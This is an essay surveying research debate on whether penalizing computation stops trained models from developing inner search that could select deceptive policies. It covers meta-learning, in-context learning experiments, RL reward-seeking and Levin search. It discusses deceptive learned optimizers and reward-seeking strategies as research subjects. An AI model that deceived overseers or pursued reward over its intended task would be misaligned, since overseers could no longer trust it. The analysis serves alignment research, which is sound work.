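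Engineers usually produce meta-learning on purpose, by training a model on a range of tasks. But Ortega and colleagues argue that it can also happen spontaneously when the model's capacity is limited and all of its data come from a single source. They warn that developers "cannot easily control" what the model learns to learn, and that undesirable properties could emerge.

For example, suppose designers train a network on the single task of predicting the next number in a long archive of daily temperatures, with a month from each of 10,000 towns. A network too small to store facts about every town will do better if it uses the first few days of each month to work out what sort of town the temperatures come from. The network has then learned to learn, although nobody presented the towns as separate tasks.

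Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation shouldn't be expected to guarantee safety where this happens, because the guarantee doesn't extend to any learning inside the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also made this connection in its *August 2019 Newsletter*, writing that the DeepMind report discusses mesa-optimization under the name "spontaneous meta-learning", independently of Hubinger and colleagues.

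A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* doubted that the two ideas were the same. As they understood it, spontaneous meta-learning means only that training on a sequence from one source can be equivalent to training on sequences from several. They had not seen the report discuss whether the trained model itself searches.

Hubinger conceded that the report's proof covers only the equivalence between one source and several, but thought it was meant to support a broader point, that a model can learn a learning algorithm even when its task isn't explicitly about learning. Hubinger argued that since a learning algorithm is a kind of search or optimization algorithm, models can also learn optimization algorithms that nobody intended.

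The last step of this reply is the weakest, because some learning algorithms don't search through anything. Suppose a model has to predict a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The best estimate of the chance of heads is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). After 7 heads in 10 flips, that is 8/12, or about 67%. A model that keeps these two tallies learns as well as anything can, but it never compares candidate policies, so it can't pick a deceptive one. It also isn't an optimizer under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires a search guided by an objective inside the system.

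In experiments on deliberate meta-learning, some models have learned about as well as possible. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained agents on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They compared these agents with Bayes-optimal agents, which start from the correct odds for each possible task and update them perfectly as evidence comes in. The trained agents behaved much like the optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar in that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

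This is good evidence that training can produce models that learn during a run, at least when the tasks vary by design, but it doesn't show that they learn by searching. Mikulik and colleagues also found that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training process, so training that reaches one has no tendency to move away from it. On tasks where keeping simple tallies is optimal, training could therefore settle on a model that learns without searching for policies.

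How a network learns from its examples can also change during training. *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* studied models that had to infer a task from examples before answering a question. The ability developed in several phases, each with a different circuit, which here means a group of neural network components that work together rather than a network of logic gates. In earlier research on a simpler task, where models only had to copy an answer from the examples, the ability arrived in a single transition. So researchers who establish that a model isn't searching at one stage of training can't assume that it won't start later.

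## 2019 to 2026: whether searching or learning is ever the fastest way

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* disputed the premise that, for some natural tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a policy and then runs it. Engineers train image classifiers because nobody knows how to write a good one by hand, but the outer learner in that argument is a perfect optimizer. It could find the finished policy directly, and that policy would run faster without a search before it. The commenter pointed out that the hope for speed penalties rests on the same reasoning. If pressure for speed removes deceptive plotting because plotting is extra work, it should also remove the search and leave only its result.

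The simplest alternative to a search is a lookup table. In a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same effect, the table needs only the best sequence of actions, so thirty moves need thirty entries. If the environment can respond to each move in two ways, thirty moves need about a billion entries. The commenter conceded that a giant lookup table might be too slow, but suggested that a program could use nested conditions to identify its task and then run a stored policy for it.

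Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function. The graph of such a function is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill, as gradient descent does, leads toward the bottom. No table can cover infinitely many convex functions, and Hubinger would have been surprised if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest method. Even for a large finite set of functions, finding the right entry in a table might take too long.

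How well this works depends on which functions come up. For x² − 6x, gradient descent that starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1 takes 36 steps to get within 0.001 of the lowest point, which is at x = 3. But every function of the form px² + qx + r with p above zero has its lowest point at −q/(2p), and a program that contains this formula needs no descent. Similarly, the commenter expected the fastest program to combine good rules that solve the problem directly, though they agreed that no table could handle infinitely many inputs. In their view, people use learning when they don't know enough to write down such rules.

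The convex example also leaves a gap in the argument, because the lowest point of a function is only a number, which can't be deceptive. The lowest point specifies a predictor when the function measures how badly each predictor fits some data. For example, when fitting a straight line to points, the total squared error is a convex function of the line's slope and height, and its lowest point gives the best-fitting line. So a fast program may sometimes have to work out a predictor while it runs. Whether it has to compare candidate predictors to do so is a separate question, and much of the later evidence bears on it.

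### Storing the policies or learning them

Hubinger also gave a reason based on the number of tasks. With few tasks, the minimal circuit would probably look like a lookup table, but each additional task makes the table larger, while a learning algorithm does about the same amount of work per task however many there are.

Suppose a stored policy takes 1,000 gates per task, and a circuit that can learn any of the tasks from examples takes 1,000,000 gates in total. For 100 tasks, the stored policies take 100,000 gates, a tenth as many as the learning circuit. At 1,000 tasks the two are equal, and at 10,000 the stored policies take ten times as many gates. The learning circuit stays the same size because the information about each task arrives with the input.

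Stored policies can share parts, which delays the crossover. If 900 of the 1,000 gates are the same for every task, N tasks take 900 + 100N gates, and the learner becomes smaller only beyond 9,991 tasks. But enough compression turns a table into a program that computes its answers. For example, a program that takes kilobytes can generate databases of chess endgames that can run to petabytes. A sensible compromise between space and time would store the most common endgames and calculate the others when needed, using the stored ones as shortcuts.

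These crossovers apply to circuits, but an ordinary program can read a single entry of a huge table. Suppose each stored policy takes 20,000 bits to write down and 1,000 steps to run, while the learner takes 100,000 bits and a million steps.

| Measure | Stored policies for N tasks | Learner | When the learner has the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates in a circuit | 1,000 × N | 1,000,000 | Beyond 1,000 tasks |
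| Steps on a machine with fast memory | About 1,000, plus log₂ N to find the entry | 1,000,000 | Never, for any table that fits in memory |
| Speed prior, in bits | 20,000 × N, plus about 10 for time | 100,000, plus about 20 for time | From the sixth task |

Looking up one of a billion sorted entries takes about 30 comparisons, and a hash table, which calculates an entry's location from the question, needs roughly the same number of steps at any size. Reading the question also takes time, but the learner has to read it too. Running time alone therefore gives no reason to learn a task whose policy is already in memory. The speed prior favors the learner here only because it also penalizes program length.

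The commenter on Hubinger's post first tried to connect circuits to programs by imagining a machine that reads a description of a circuit and simulates its gates one by one. On that machine, the fastest program would be the smallest circuit. The commenter later withdrew the point, because the fact that such a machine exists doesn't mean its speed prior is typical.

When tasks arrive with new data, however, no program has enough memory to store every answer in advance. An input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe, and twenty labelled photographs contain far more than 300 bits. A program can store a finished policy for telling sparrows from finches, but not one for every set of examples it might be given, so some of the work has to happen after the examples arrive. The objection that a fast program would already contain the answer is therefore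 strong for recurring tasks but weak for tasks defined by new examples.

Neural networks fall somewhere between circuits and programs. A dense network resembles a circuit because it performs all its multiplications on every input. A mixture-of-experts network runs only a few of its parts on each input, so it can hold much more knowledge for the same running time. If the outer learner penalizes only the computation in each run, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the penalty for storing policies and weakens the pressure to learn them during the run.

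### Does a fixed budget leave room for search?

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize computation. Engineers choose the size of the network beforehand, and gradient descent then adjusts the network's settings to perform as well as possible within that size. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued that this setup already removes most of the reason to expect a search. He imagined a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. In such a network, any computation used for searching is unavailable for running a better policy.

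That budget comes to 5 billion operations. If judging one candidate takes 500 million, the network can consider ten candidates, and choosing the best of ten narrows the possibilities by only about 3.3 bits. Or it can use all 5 billion operations on one policy that maps the input directly to an action. Unless the candidates differ greatly in ways that are hard to foresee, the single policy may well do better.

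Vendrov thought that programmers overestimate how natural search is because they prize short programs. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. The program is very short, but ten different items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so sorting them takes millions of shuffles on average. Insertion sort, which puts each item in its place among the earlier ones, needs at most 45 comparisons for the same list. Someone who cares only about program length might choose bogosort, but a learner with a fixed computing budget has no reason to choose it.

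Vendrov's claim covers only processes that evaluate candidates and return the best. A thermostat holds a room near a target temperature without comparing plans, and training might well favor more elaborate versions of that kind of control. Vendrov also expected search to survive where there are few regularities to exploit, as in mazes that change at random. On this view, evolution is a poor guide to ordinary training, because the genome tightly limits the length of what evolution can pass on, while modern networks have parameters to spare.

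When someone asked how this fit with the minimal-circuit argument, Vendrov replied that Hubinger had asked whether a speed penalty could rule out deception completely, while his own post was about what training usually produces. The two claims can both be true, because a search might be the smallest solution to some unusual set of tasks and still be rare in trained networks.

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), John Wentworth thought Vendrov had the wrong kind of search in mind. Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The process doesn't have to list whole plans and compare them. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce, and then picks a store close to where they will be at that time.

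Suppose there are 100 possible times, 12 stores and 10 routes. Comparing every complete plan requires checking 12,000 combinations, but choosing the time, then the store, then the route requires checking only 122 options. This shortcut can miss the best plan if the choices affect one another, as when the best store is open only at an inconvenient hour. A commenter objected that picking a store still involves going through candidates. Wentworth agreed, but said that this takes little computation once the large problem is split into small ones.

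General methods can also produce the shortcuts. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem and use its solution as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the direct distance from each square to the exit, and a search can try the squares with the shortest distance first. On an open grid with the exit 20 squares straight ahead, a search that spreads out evenly may examine up to 841 squares, while one that follows the distance examines 21. Walls reduce the advantage, but the example shows that a fairly capable search could fit within Vendrov's budget if its candidates were well chosen.

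Wentworth gave two reasons to expect training to find such methods. First, search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, and the same route-finder can plan the trip to Sacramento. A component that accepts any destination is therefore more useful than one built for Seattle. Second, compact solutions take up more of the space of possible parameter settings. In a network with ten on-off parameters, a solution that fixes four of them works for 64 settings of the network, while one that fixes eight works for only 4, so a random starting point is 16 times as likely to land on the more compact solution.

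Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that the world creates pressure for generality. Agents often face situations they have never met, so they can't have memorized what to do. Wentworth accepted this as an important point missing from the post. It is also a better answer to the table objection than compactness, because more storage doesn't help with a case nobody foresaw.

Vendrov accepted the point about general methods for finding shortcuts, and so came to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to emerge in trained networks despite the computation it takes. But he thought the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which can run one component repeatedly. The transformers of 2022, the design behind most language models, pass each input through a fixed stack of layers once. Language models now commonly write out long chains of reasoning and read them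 back before they answer, so the same layers can work on one subproblem after another. This answers Vendrov's objection for these models, although the reasoning also adds computation that a speed penalty would count.

Vendrov didn't accept the argument from compactness. He attributed the success of large networks on new data to training that keeps their weights small, which is not the same as keeping their descriptions short. If short descriptions were the reason, he argued, engineers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth of its parameters or less, but shrinking it by a factor of about two already caused serious losses. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be nearly equivalent, and that a model's parameters can have a lot of freedom to vary even if none of them can be deleted individually. Compression experiments can't easily settle the argument, since failure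 to compress a network may only reflect the limits of the compression method.

### What would count as a search

Part of the dispute was about what counts as search. Vendrov considered Gauss-Jordan elimination, a relative of the elimination method in the discussion of Demski's argument, a clear case of solving a problem without search, because it computes the answer without considering alternatives. Wentworth's definition excludes this method only if it handles too narrow a range of problems. Oliver Sourbut objected under Wentworth's post that fitting a line by a direct matrix calculation shouldn't count as search unless the system also considers whether that calculation is the right one to use.

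The same uncertainty came up in a discussion of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. The complete program searches tens of thousands of positions before each move. Its neural network can also suggest a move without that search, and engineers trained it to imitate the search's results. Vendrov expected that the network alone was not searching, while another participant thought it was probably the clearest case of search in any system of the time. They concluded that they were probably using different definitions. *Searching for Search*, a follow-up discussion from November 2022, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

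The minimal-circuit argument depends on whether a process inside the model chooses among policies by some criterion that a deceptive policy might meet. A process that compares thousands of policies one by one clearly does this. So does a more selective planner, if its plans include policies that it then runs. A formula that turns data directly into one predictor doesn't, for the same reason that the tallies that predict a biased coin don't.

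### The point at which transformers stop memorizing

Experiments on small transformers can show when training favors a model that learns new tasks over one that stores known tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next output of a hidden linear rule from up to 16 examples. The rule multiplied each of eight input numbers by its own weight, summed the results and added random noise. The researchers varied the number of different rules in training from a handful to about a million.

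They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor averages all the rules from training, counting a rule more heavily the better it fits the examples. It is the best possible predictor for the training rules. The other is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the hidden weights from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly toward zero. It is the best possible predictor when the weights are drawn from a bell curve.

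A case with one hidden weight shows the difference. Suppose training contained only the weights 1 and 3, the noise has variance 0.25, and the first example has input 1 and output 2.2. The memorizing predictor averages the two training weights, counting each weight w in proportion to exp(−(2.2 − w)² / 0.5). This gives 17% to the weight 1 and 83% to the weight 3, for an estimate of 2.66. Ridge regression estimates 2.2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.76. If the true weight is 2.2, ridge regression's estimate approaches 2.2 with further examples, while the memorizing predictor's approaches 3, the nearer of the two training weights.

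With up to about 64 rules in training, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor and failed on new rules. As the number rose, they moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules for their standard network. More training examples per rule made the network more like the memorizing predictor below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though the memorizing predictor would still have scored better in training.

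The researchers also checked whether the network was just memorizing imprecisely. They blurred the memorizing predictor's stored rules by the amount that gave the best results on new rules, and the network still outperformed the blurred predictor. They also tested new rules halfway between pairs of training rules. A network trained on 32 rules did poorly, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

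This is a crossover of the kind Hubinger predicted, but the roles are partly reversed. In the gate example, storing the policies was the direct method and learning took more work. Here the learner, ridge regression, is both shorter and faster. The task carries no label, so the memorizing predictor has to search through every rule it has stored and compare each one with the examples. With 16,384 rules of eight weights each, that takes 131,072 multiplications per example. Ridge regression has to solve a system of eight equations, which takes on the order of 512 operations regardless of how many rules there were in training.

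These networks support the claim that varied tasks favor learning during the run, but they leave the claim about search open, because matching ridge regression's answers doesn't show how a transformer gets them. Some researchers have proposed that transformers run steps of gradient descent inside their layers, and Raventós and colleagues note that this still needs testing on trained networks. Even if it is true, Vendrov said he wouldn't call a few such steps very search-like, because training would already have done most of the work by building in the starting point and the error signal.

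The closest the study came to varying computation was changing the size of the network. A smaller transformer, with 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width, switched to ridge regression between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, about an eighth of the number the standard network needed. Making the small network either deeper or wider raised its threshold. By the usual formula for this design, the small network also has about an eighth as many weights, which suggests that storage sets the threshold. But widening the standard network further made no difference, so the threshold can't always be proportional to the number of weights.

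Less computation thus appeared to favor the learner, which fits the gate count for circuits but is the opposite of what Demski's argument implies. But a network with fewer layers has less room to store rules as well as less time to compute, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Running the same layers repeatedly would add computation without storage, and a mixture-of-experts design would add storage with little extra computation. Comparing such networks would test speed pressure better than comparing large networks with small ones.

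### Learning that appears and then fades

Several studies had found that a network can handle new tasks early in training by learning during the run, but that this ability can later give way to memorization. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced this effect in three settings and offered a single explanation for it.

One setting used the linear rules from Raventós and colleagues. In another, the network saw colored balls drawn from an urn, one at a time, and had to estimate the chance of each color. In the third, it saw a sequence of labeled items and had to give the label of one of them. The researchers varied the number of tasks and the length of training. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first behaved like predictors that can handle any task of the right kind, then gradually became more like predictors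 limited to the training tasks.

The explanation weighs how well each predictor fits the training data against how complicated it is. If N is the number of training steps and D is the number of tasks, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

ΔL is how much more accurate memorizing is on the training tasks, and the last term is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants α, β and γ depend on the network and the setting. Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy and the general predictor dominates. The evidence for memorizing then grows, but at a slowing rate, because N has an exponent below 1.

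Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose α is 0.5, which makes the outer exponent 2. If adding tasks doubles the complexity penalty and halves the advantage in accuracy, the fraction becomes four times as large and the switch takes 16 times as long to happen. If the two predictors' answers become almost identical, the switch may not happen within any practical length of training.

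Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the networks' predictions in some conditions and tested the resulting formula on others. The formula explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions for linear rules and matched their labels 92% of the time in the classification setting. That is impressive for three constants, but the researchers had chosen settings where two predictors account for most of the behavior, and they acknowledge that other tasks may need more.

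Their results also cast some doubt on how sharp the earlier threshold is. In the urn setting, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorizing, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only toward the general solution. Raventós and colleagues had some reason to think the threshold was real, because it did not change when they trained small networks for four times as long. But a switch that comes later as the number of tasks grows could look the same in both sets of experiments. The distinction makes little difference for most practical purposes, but it matters to anyone who hopes to infer from a short training run what a model does at the end of a long one.

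Complexity in the formula means length, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor and taking the smallest file. Storing more tasks makes the memorizing predictor's file larger, whatever its running time. The researchers also found that wider networks memorized more readily, and that the estimated complexity penalty fell exponentially with width. As in the experiments with linear rules, widening the network increases computation and storage together. The other variations changed the number of tasks, the length of training or the type of problem.

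None of the general predictors in the three settings has to choose among policies. In the urn setting, a running count of each color is enough, as with the biased coin. For the linear rules, the predictor uses ridge regression. For the labels, it can compare the query with the items it has just seen. These tasks are too simple to require a planner, so they provide little evidence about whether harder tasks would.

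### Variety in reinforcement learning

Harder tasks are now common in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out behavior and training strengthens whatever scores well. On these tasks, the general solution can be a strategy with a goal of its own. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what earns reward and then does it. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes this trait more likely to emerge.

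More varied training environments would leave less training for habits that are useful in only one of them. Suppose 10,000 updates are split evenly among the environments. With ten environments, such a habit gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments it gets ten, while a strategy that is useful everywhere still gets all 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019 with a model of an outer learner that spreads a limited budget over many tasks.

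*Physics of RL* examines the same competition in a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. For example, if making the reasoning ten times rarer doubles the variety needed, making it a hundred times rarer multiplies the variety needed by about four.

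Seeking reward takes more computation than following a habit, because the model has to work out what the score depends on each time. Suppose this adds 200 words of reasoning per task, and a speed penalty subtracts 0.001 points per word. Seeking reward then has to raise the average score by more than 0.2 points before the penalty to beat habits. It can't do that in ten familiar environments where habits already earn 0.9 points out of 1. But in 1,000 varied environments where habits earn only 0.5, a reward-seeking strategy that earns 0.8 before the penalty still does better, with 0.6 after it.

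## 2022: why the fastest search does not return the fastest solution

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (March 2022), Hubinger argued that the fastest way to search over algorithms is heavily biased toward the most "reachable" ones, meaning those the search can find soonest. These are probably simple, because an algorithm that is easy to specify is likely to be easy to find. If varied tasks do favor a model that searches, a speed penalty on that model could therefore bring back the problem with simplicity priors.

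The step from "reachable" to "simple" is weaker than the rest of the argument, because which programs are easy to reach depends on the search. If training has given the search ready-made parts, it may find a long program built from three of them before a short program that uses none.

Hubinger also conceded that the problem may not be unique to speed priors. The simplest search won't necessarily rank its candidates by the same measure of simplicity that selected it, because it has to use a cruder one that it can compute, such as the length of the candidate as written. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a December 2022 review of the debate, adds that once the tasks are varied enough and the model is large enough, speed and simplicity priors both select models that learn, so going back to a simplicity prior would not remove the inner search.

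### Where the time goes

A breakdown of a search's running time, also from 2022, shows how little of the penalty falls on the found solution:

total time = n(m + f + l) + f*

Here n is the number of candidates. Generating each one takes m steps, running it on test cases takes f steps, and scoring the results takes l steps. The last term, f*, is the time the winning candidate takes to run on the actual input.

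Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates, and each takes 20 steps to generate, 50 to run and 10 to score. The winner then runs once more, for 50 steps. The total is 80,050 steps, and the final run is about 0.06% of it. A winner twice as fast would save 25 steps, while trying one candidate fewer would save 80. So a speed penalty rewards stopping the search slightly earlier more than finding a solution that runs in half the time.

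The final run makes up a larger share of a short search, about 6% with ten candidates and 38% with one. More thorough testing makes the share smaller. If each test runs a candidate on twenty examples, f rises to 1,000 while f* stays at 50, and with 1,000 candidates the final run is 0.005% of the total.

But the candidates' running times also count during testing. If every candidate in the first example took one step less to run, the model would save 1,001 steps. The penalty therefore favors a pool of candidates that are fast on average, provided that running them is a large part of the work. If generating a candidate took 5,000 steps instead of 20, running it would account for only about 1% of the steps in each test. The penalty would then mostly favor candidates that are quick to generate, which are again likely to be simple ones.

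A low average running time across candidates also does not guarantee a fast solution. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates fail after 10 steps each, and the ten that work take 500 steps each. The average is about 15 steps, but the search returns a solution that takes 500.

Training can also reduce the number of candidates. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, studied idealized searchers that can check any proposed answer. Such a searcher can always succeed by brute force, so it has a reason to learn only if its time is penalized. Learning then helps by narrowing where it looks. They showed that if the training data shorten the description of a solution by b bits, the search for it becomes 2^b times as fast.

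Ten bits of such knowledge would reduce a search from about 1,000 candidates to about one and raise the final run's share from 0.06% to 38%. So the better the stored knowledge, the more of the penalty falls on the found solution. But with that much knowledge stored, the inner search has hardly anything left to choose, and the outer learner has in effect picked the solution itself, much as Demski expected it to.

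### When another test is worthwhile

Economists have studied when to stop a costly search. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora in front of several closed boxes. Opening a box costs a fee and reveals a reward, and when Pandora stops, she keeps the largest reward she has found. Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price", the reward at which Pandora would be indifferent between keeping what she has and opening that box. If rewards arrive without delay, the reservation price z satisfies

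c = ∫_z^∞ (x − z) dF(x),

where c is the fee and F is the probability distribution of the reward x. The right-hand side is the average improvement over z, counting a worse reward as no improvement. Weitzman proved that Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she holds a reward higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

The same reasoning applies to a search over programs, where testing a candidate is like opening a box and the reward is the running time that program saves later. Achille and Soatto also apply Pandora's problem to AI agents that can forecast how much further effort would improve their answer.

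The following example is invented, and is not from Weitzman's paper. Suppose candidates' running times are spread evenly between 0 and 100 steps, every candidate works, and testing one costs 60 steps. The model will run the winner k times. If the best candidate so far takes z steps, the next one has a z/100 chance of being faster, and a faster one saves z/2 steps per run on average. Another test is therefore worth its cost only while k · (z/100) · (z/2) is more than 60. The search should accept any candidate that takes less than z steps, where

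60 = kz² / 200.

| Times the model runs the winner | Accepts candidates that take less than | Average number of tests | Average running time of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any time | 1 | 50 steps |
| 10 | 35 steps | 2.9 | 17 steps |
| 100 | 11 steps | 9.1 | 5.5 steps |
| 1,000 | 3.5 steps | 29 | 1.7 steps |

If the solution will run only once, the search should accept the first candidate. Even if that candidate takes the full 100 steps, another would save only 50 on average, and testing it takes 60. If the solution will run 100 times, the search should keep testing until it finds a candidate that takes less than about 11 steps. On average, it then uses about 550 steps on tests and another 550 on running the chosen candidate, compared with a total of 5,060 for accepting the first one. But returns diminish quickly, since a hundredfold increase in runs lowers the threshold only tenfold.

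Reuse also matters less when working solutions are rare. If only one candidate in 100 works, finding another takes an average of 100 tests, or 6,000 steps. With 100 runs, replacing even the slowest solution would save only 5,000 steps on average, so the search should again take the first one that works. Holding out for the 11-step threshold would be justified only with 10,000 runs. Working solutions are presumably rare for hard problems, where a model has the most reason to search.

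### What a fast search tries first

Weitzman's selection rule determines the order of the search as well as when it ends. In one example, a firm can research either of two technologies. The first would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, while the second has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first is also cheaper and quicker to research. Yet the firm should start with the second, because a success there would end the search. For a similar example, the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

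Reusing a solution can also change what kind of solution the search looks for. Suppose, in another invented case, that a search can draw from two families of candidates, all of which work. Candidates in the first family take 50 steps, while in the second, one in five takes 10 steps and the rest take 100. Each test takes 60 steps. If the model runs the chosen candidate once, the search should take one from the first family, for a total of 110 steps. If the model runs it ten times, the search should keep drawing from the second family until it finds a 10-step candidate. This takes five tests on average, for an average total of 400 steps, compared with 560 for the first family. The two totals are equal at six runs.

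If all working solutions are equally valuable, Weitzman's rule simplifies to testing next the candidate with the highest probability of success per step spent generating and testing it. This makes Hubinger's word "reachable" more precise and shows that it depends partly on speed. Suppose one candidate has a 10% chance of working and takes 50 steps to test, while another has a 4% chance and takes 10. The second has twice the chance per step, so the search should test it first. But if generating either one takes an additional 1,000 steps, the difference in running time hardly matters, and the search should start with the 10% candidate.

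Achille and Soatto reach a related result for a search that guesses one candidate at a time and runs each to the end. They first show that if the search samples from a prior that ignores running time, the average running time can be infinite, even if every program eventually stops. This happens, for example, when there are infinitely many programs and each runs for a number of steps equal to one divided by its probability of being drawn. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn runs for a million steps, so it adds one step to the average. Every other program also adds one step, so the average is infinite.

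They then divide each candidate's probability by its running time and sample in proportion to the result, which they note is closely related to a speed prior. The expected total time to find a solution becomes T/p, where T is that solution's running time and p is its original probability. For example, suppose a search is equally likely to guess a program that takes 10 steps or one that takes 1,000. If only the fast program works, plain guessing takes 1,010 steps on average and weighted guessing takes 20. If only the slow program works, plain guessing still takes 1,010 steps on average, but weighted guessing takes 2,000.

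This is a good reason to expect an efficient search to favor fast candidates in some settings. But it requires estimating how long each candidate will take before running it. Exact weights would take far too long to calculate, so Achille and Soatto suggest training a system to estimate both the chance of success and the running time. A speed penalty might encourage a model to learn such estimates, as long as making them takes less time than it saves.

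### Giving up on slow candidates

In Weitzman's model, Pandora cannot stop halfway through opening a box and get part of the fee back. Weitzman lists backing out of a project among the things the model omits. A search over programs can stop running a candidate at any step, so there is a reason to select for speed even if the winning program is used only once.

Suppose half of all candidates take 1 step and half take 1,000, all of them work, and each takes 10 steps to generate. Without a cutoff, the search runs the first candidate until it finishes, for an average total of about 510 steps. If the search stops each candidate after 1 step, each attempt takes 11 steps and succeeds half the time, so the average total is 22. The search then also returns a 1-step solution every time, even though the solution's speed matters only because it shortens the model's own run.

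The cutoff helps only if fast candidates are common enough and new candidates take few steps to generate. In the example, it stops helping when fewer than about 1.1% of candidates are fast. If half the candidates are fast but each takes 1,000 steps to generate, the cutoff raises the average from about 1,500 steps to about 2,000, so the search does better to let each candidate finish.

A search can use restarts even when the best cutoff isn't known in advance. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies restarts to robot motion planning, where an algorithm's running time depends partly on luck. It draws on a 1993 schedule by Luby and colleagues, which mixes many short attempts with a few longer ones. If the best possible strategy takes T steps on average, this schedule takes at most on the order of T log T, and no schedule can guarantee better without information about how the running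 times vary. So a simple search could give up on slow candidates without first identifying them.

### Dovetailing and Levin search

A search can also keep slow candidates running while it tries others. Dovetailing does this for an endless list of programs. In each round, the search adds the next program and runs every program added so far for one more step. It returns the first one that finishes and passes the test.

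Dovetailing, which means running programs side by side, is a natural choice even for a search selected only for simplicity. A search that ran programs one after another would get stuck on the first that never stops, unless it stored information about which programs to skip, and no general method can work out which ones those are. Dovetailing takes only a few lines of code, so selecting for simplicity could produce a search that also favors speed.

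The size of this preference follows from the order of the list. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a program of length L bits joins it in about round 2^L, because there are about that many shorter programs. If the program needs t steps, it finishes in about round 2^L + t. Changing how many programs the search adds per round, or how many steps it runs of each, changes the weights of these terms. In general, a dovetailing search returns the working program with the lowest value of

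a × running time + b × 2^(length).

Because the length term grows exponentially, it soon outweighs running time. Suppose programs A and B both solve the task. A is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, while B is 25 bits long and takes 10 steps. A joins the list after about a million rounds and B after about 34 million, so the search returns A. To return B, the search would have to add about 33,000 programs per round. Dovetailing therefore selects almost entirely by length unless the running times are enormous. Attempts in 2022 to find a dovetailing search that applies the outer learner's own prior to its candidates failed.

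Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, shares out the time differently. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short non-technical guide, introduces it with just two algorithms. If nobody knows which is faster, one can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone. Levin search extends the idea to all programs by giving each program a fraction 2^(−L) of the total time, where L is its length in bits. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the resulting bound on the search's running time:

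total time ≤ 2^L × (time to run the program + time to check its answer).

This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the one with the lowest product sets the bound. Excluding checking time, the product is about 1.05 billion for A and 336 million for B. Levin search therefore finds B first, even though it gives A 32 times as much time as B.

Schmidhuber's FAST procedure applies the same preference through its phases. Filan and colleagues show that a program first finishes in the phase whose number is the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, rounded up. A therefore finishes in phase 30 and B in phase 29. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber builds FAST from Levin search by removing the test for a correct answer, so that the procedure computes everything. He then derives the speed prior from the phases.

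Even so, the prior and the search can rank programs differently. Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's prior, which gives A more than ten times the weight of B. An outer learner using this prior would favor A, but an inner search running through the same phases would return B. So using the same procedure at both levels isn't enough for forwarding.

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber points out that Levin search's time limits cover creating and testing a candidate as well as running it, so the search penalizes results that are hard to check. If B's answer took 5,000 steps to check, the search would return A. Levin search therefore favors short programs that are quick to run and easy to check.

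The more serious limitation is the factor 2^L. For a program of only 500 bits, it is about 10^150, and Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond this size don't make sense in our universe. A model under a speed penalty couldn't use such a blind search and would need a much better informed one. We can't learn much about that kind of search from dovetailing or Levin search.

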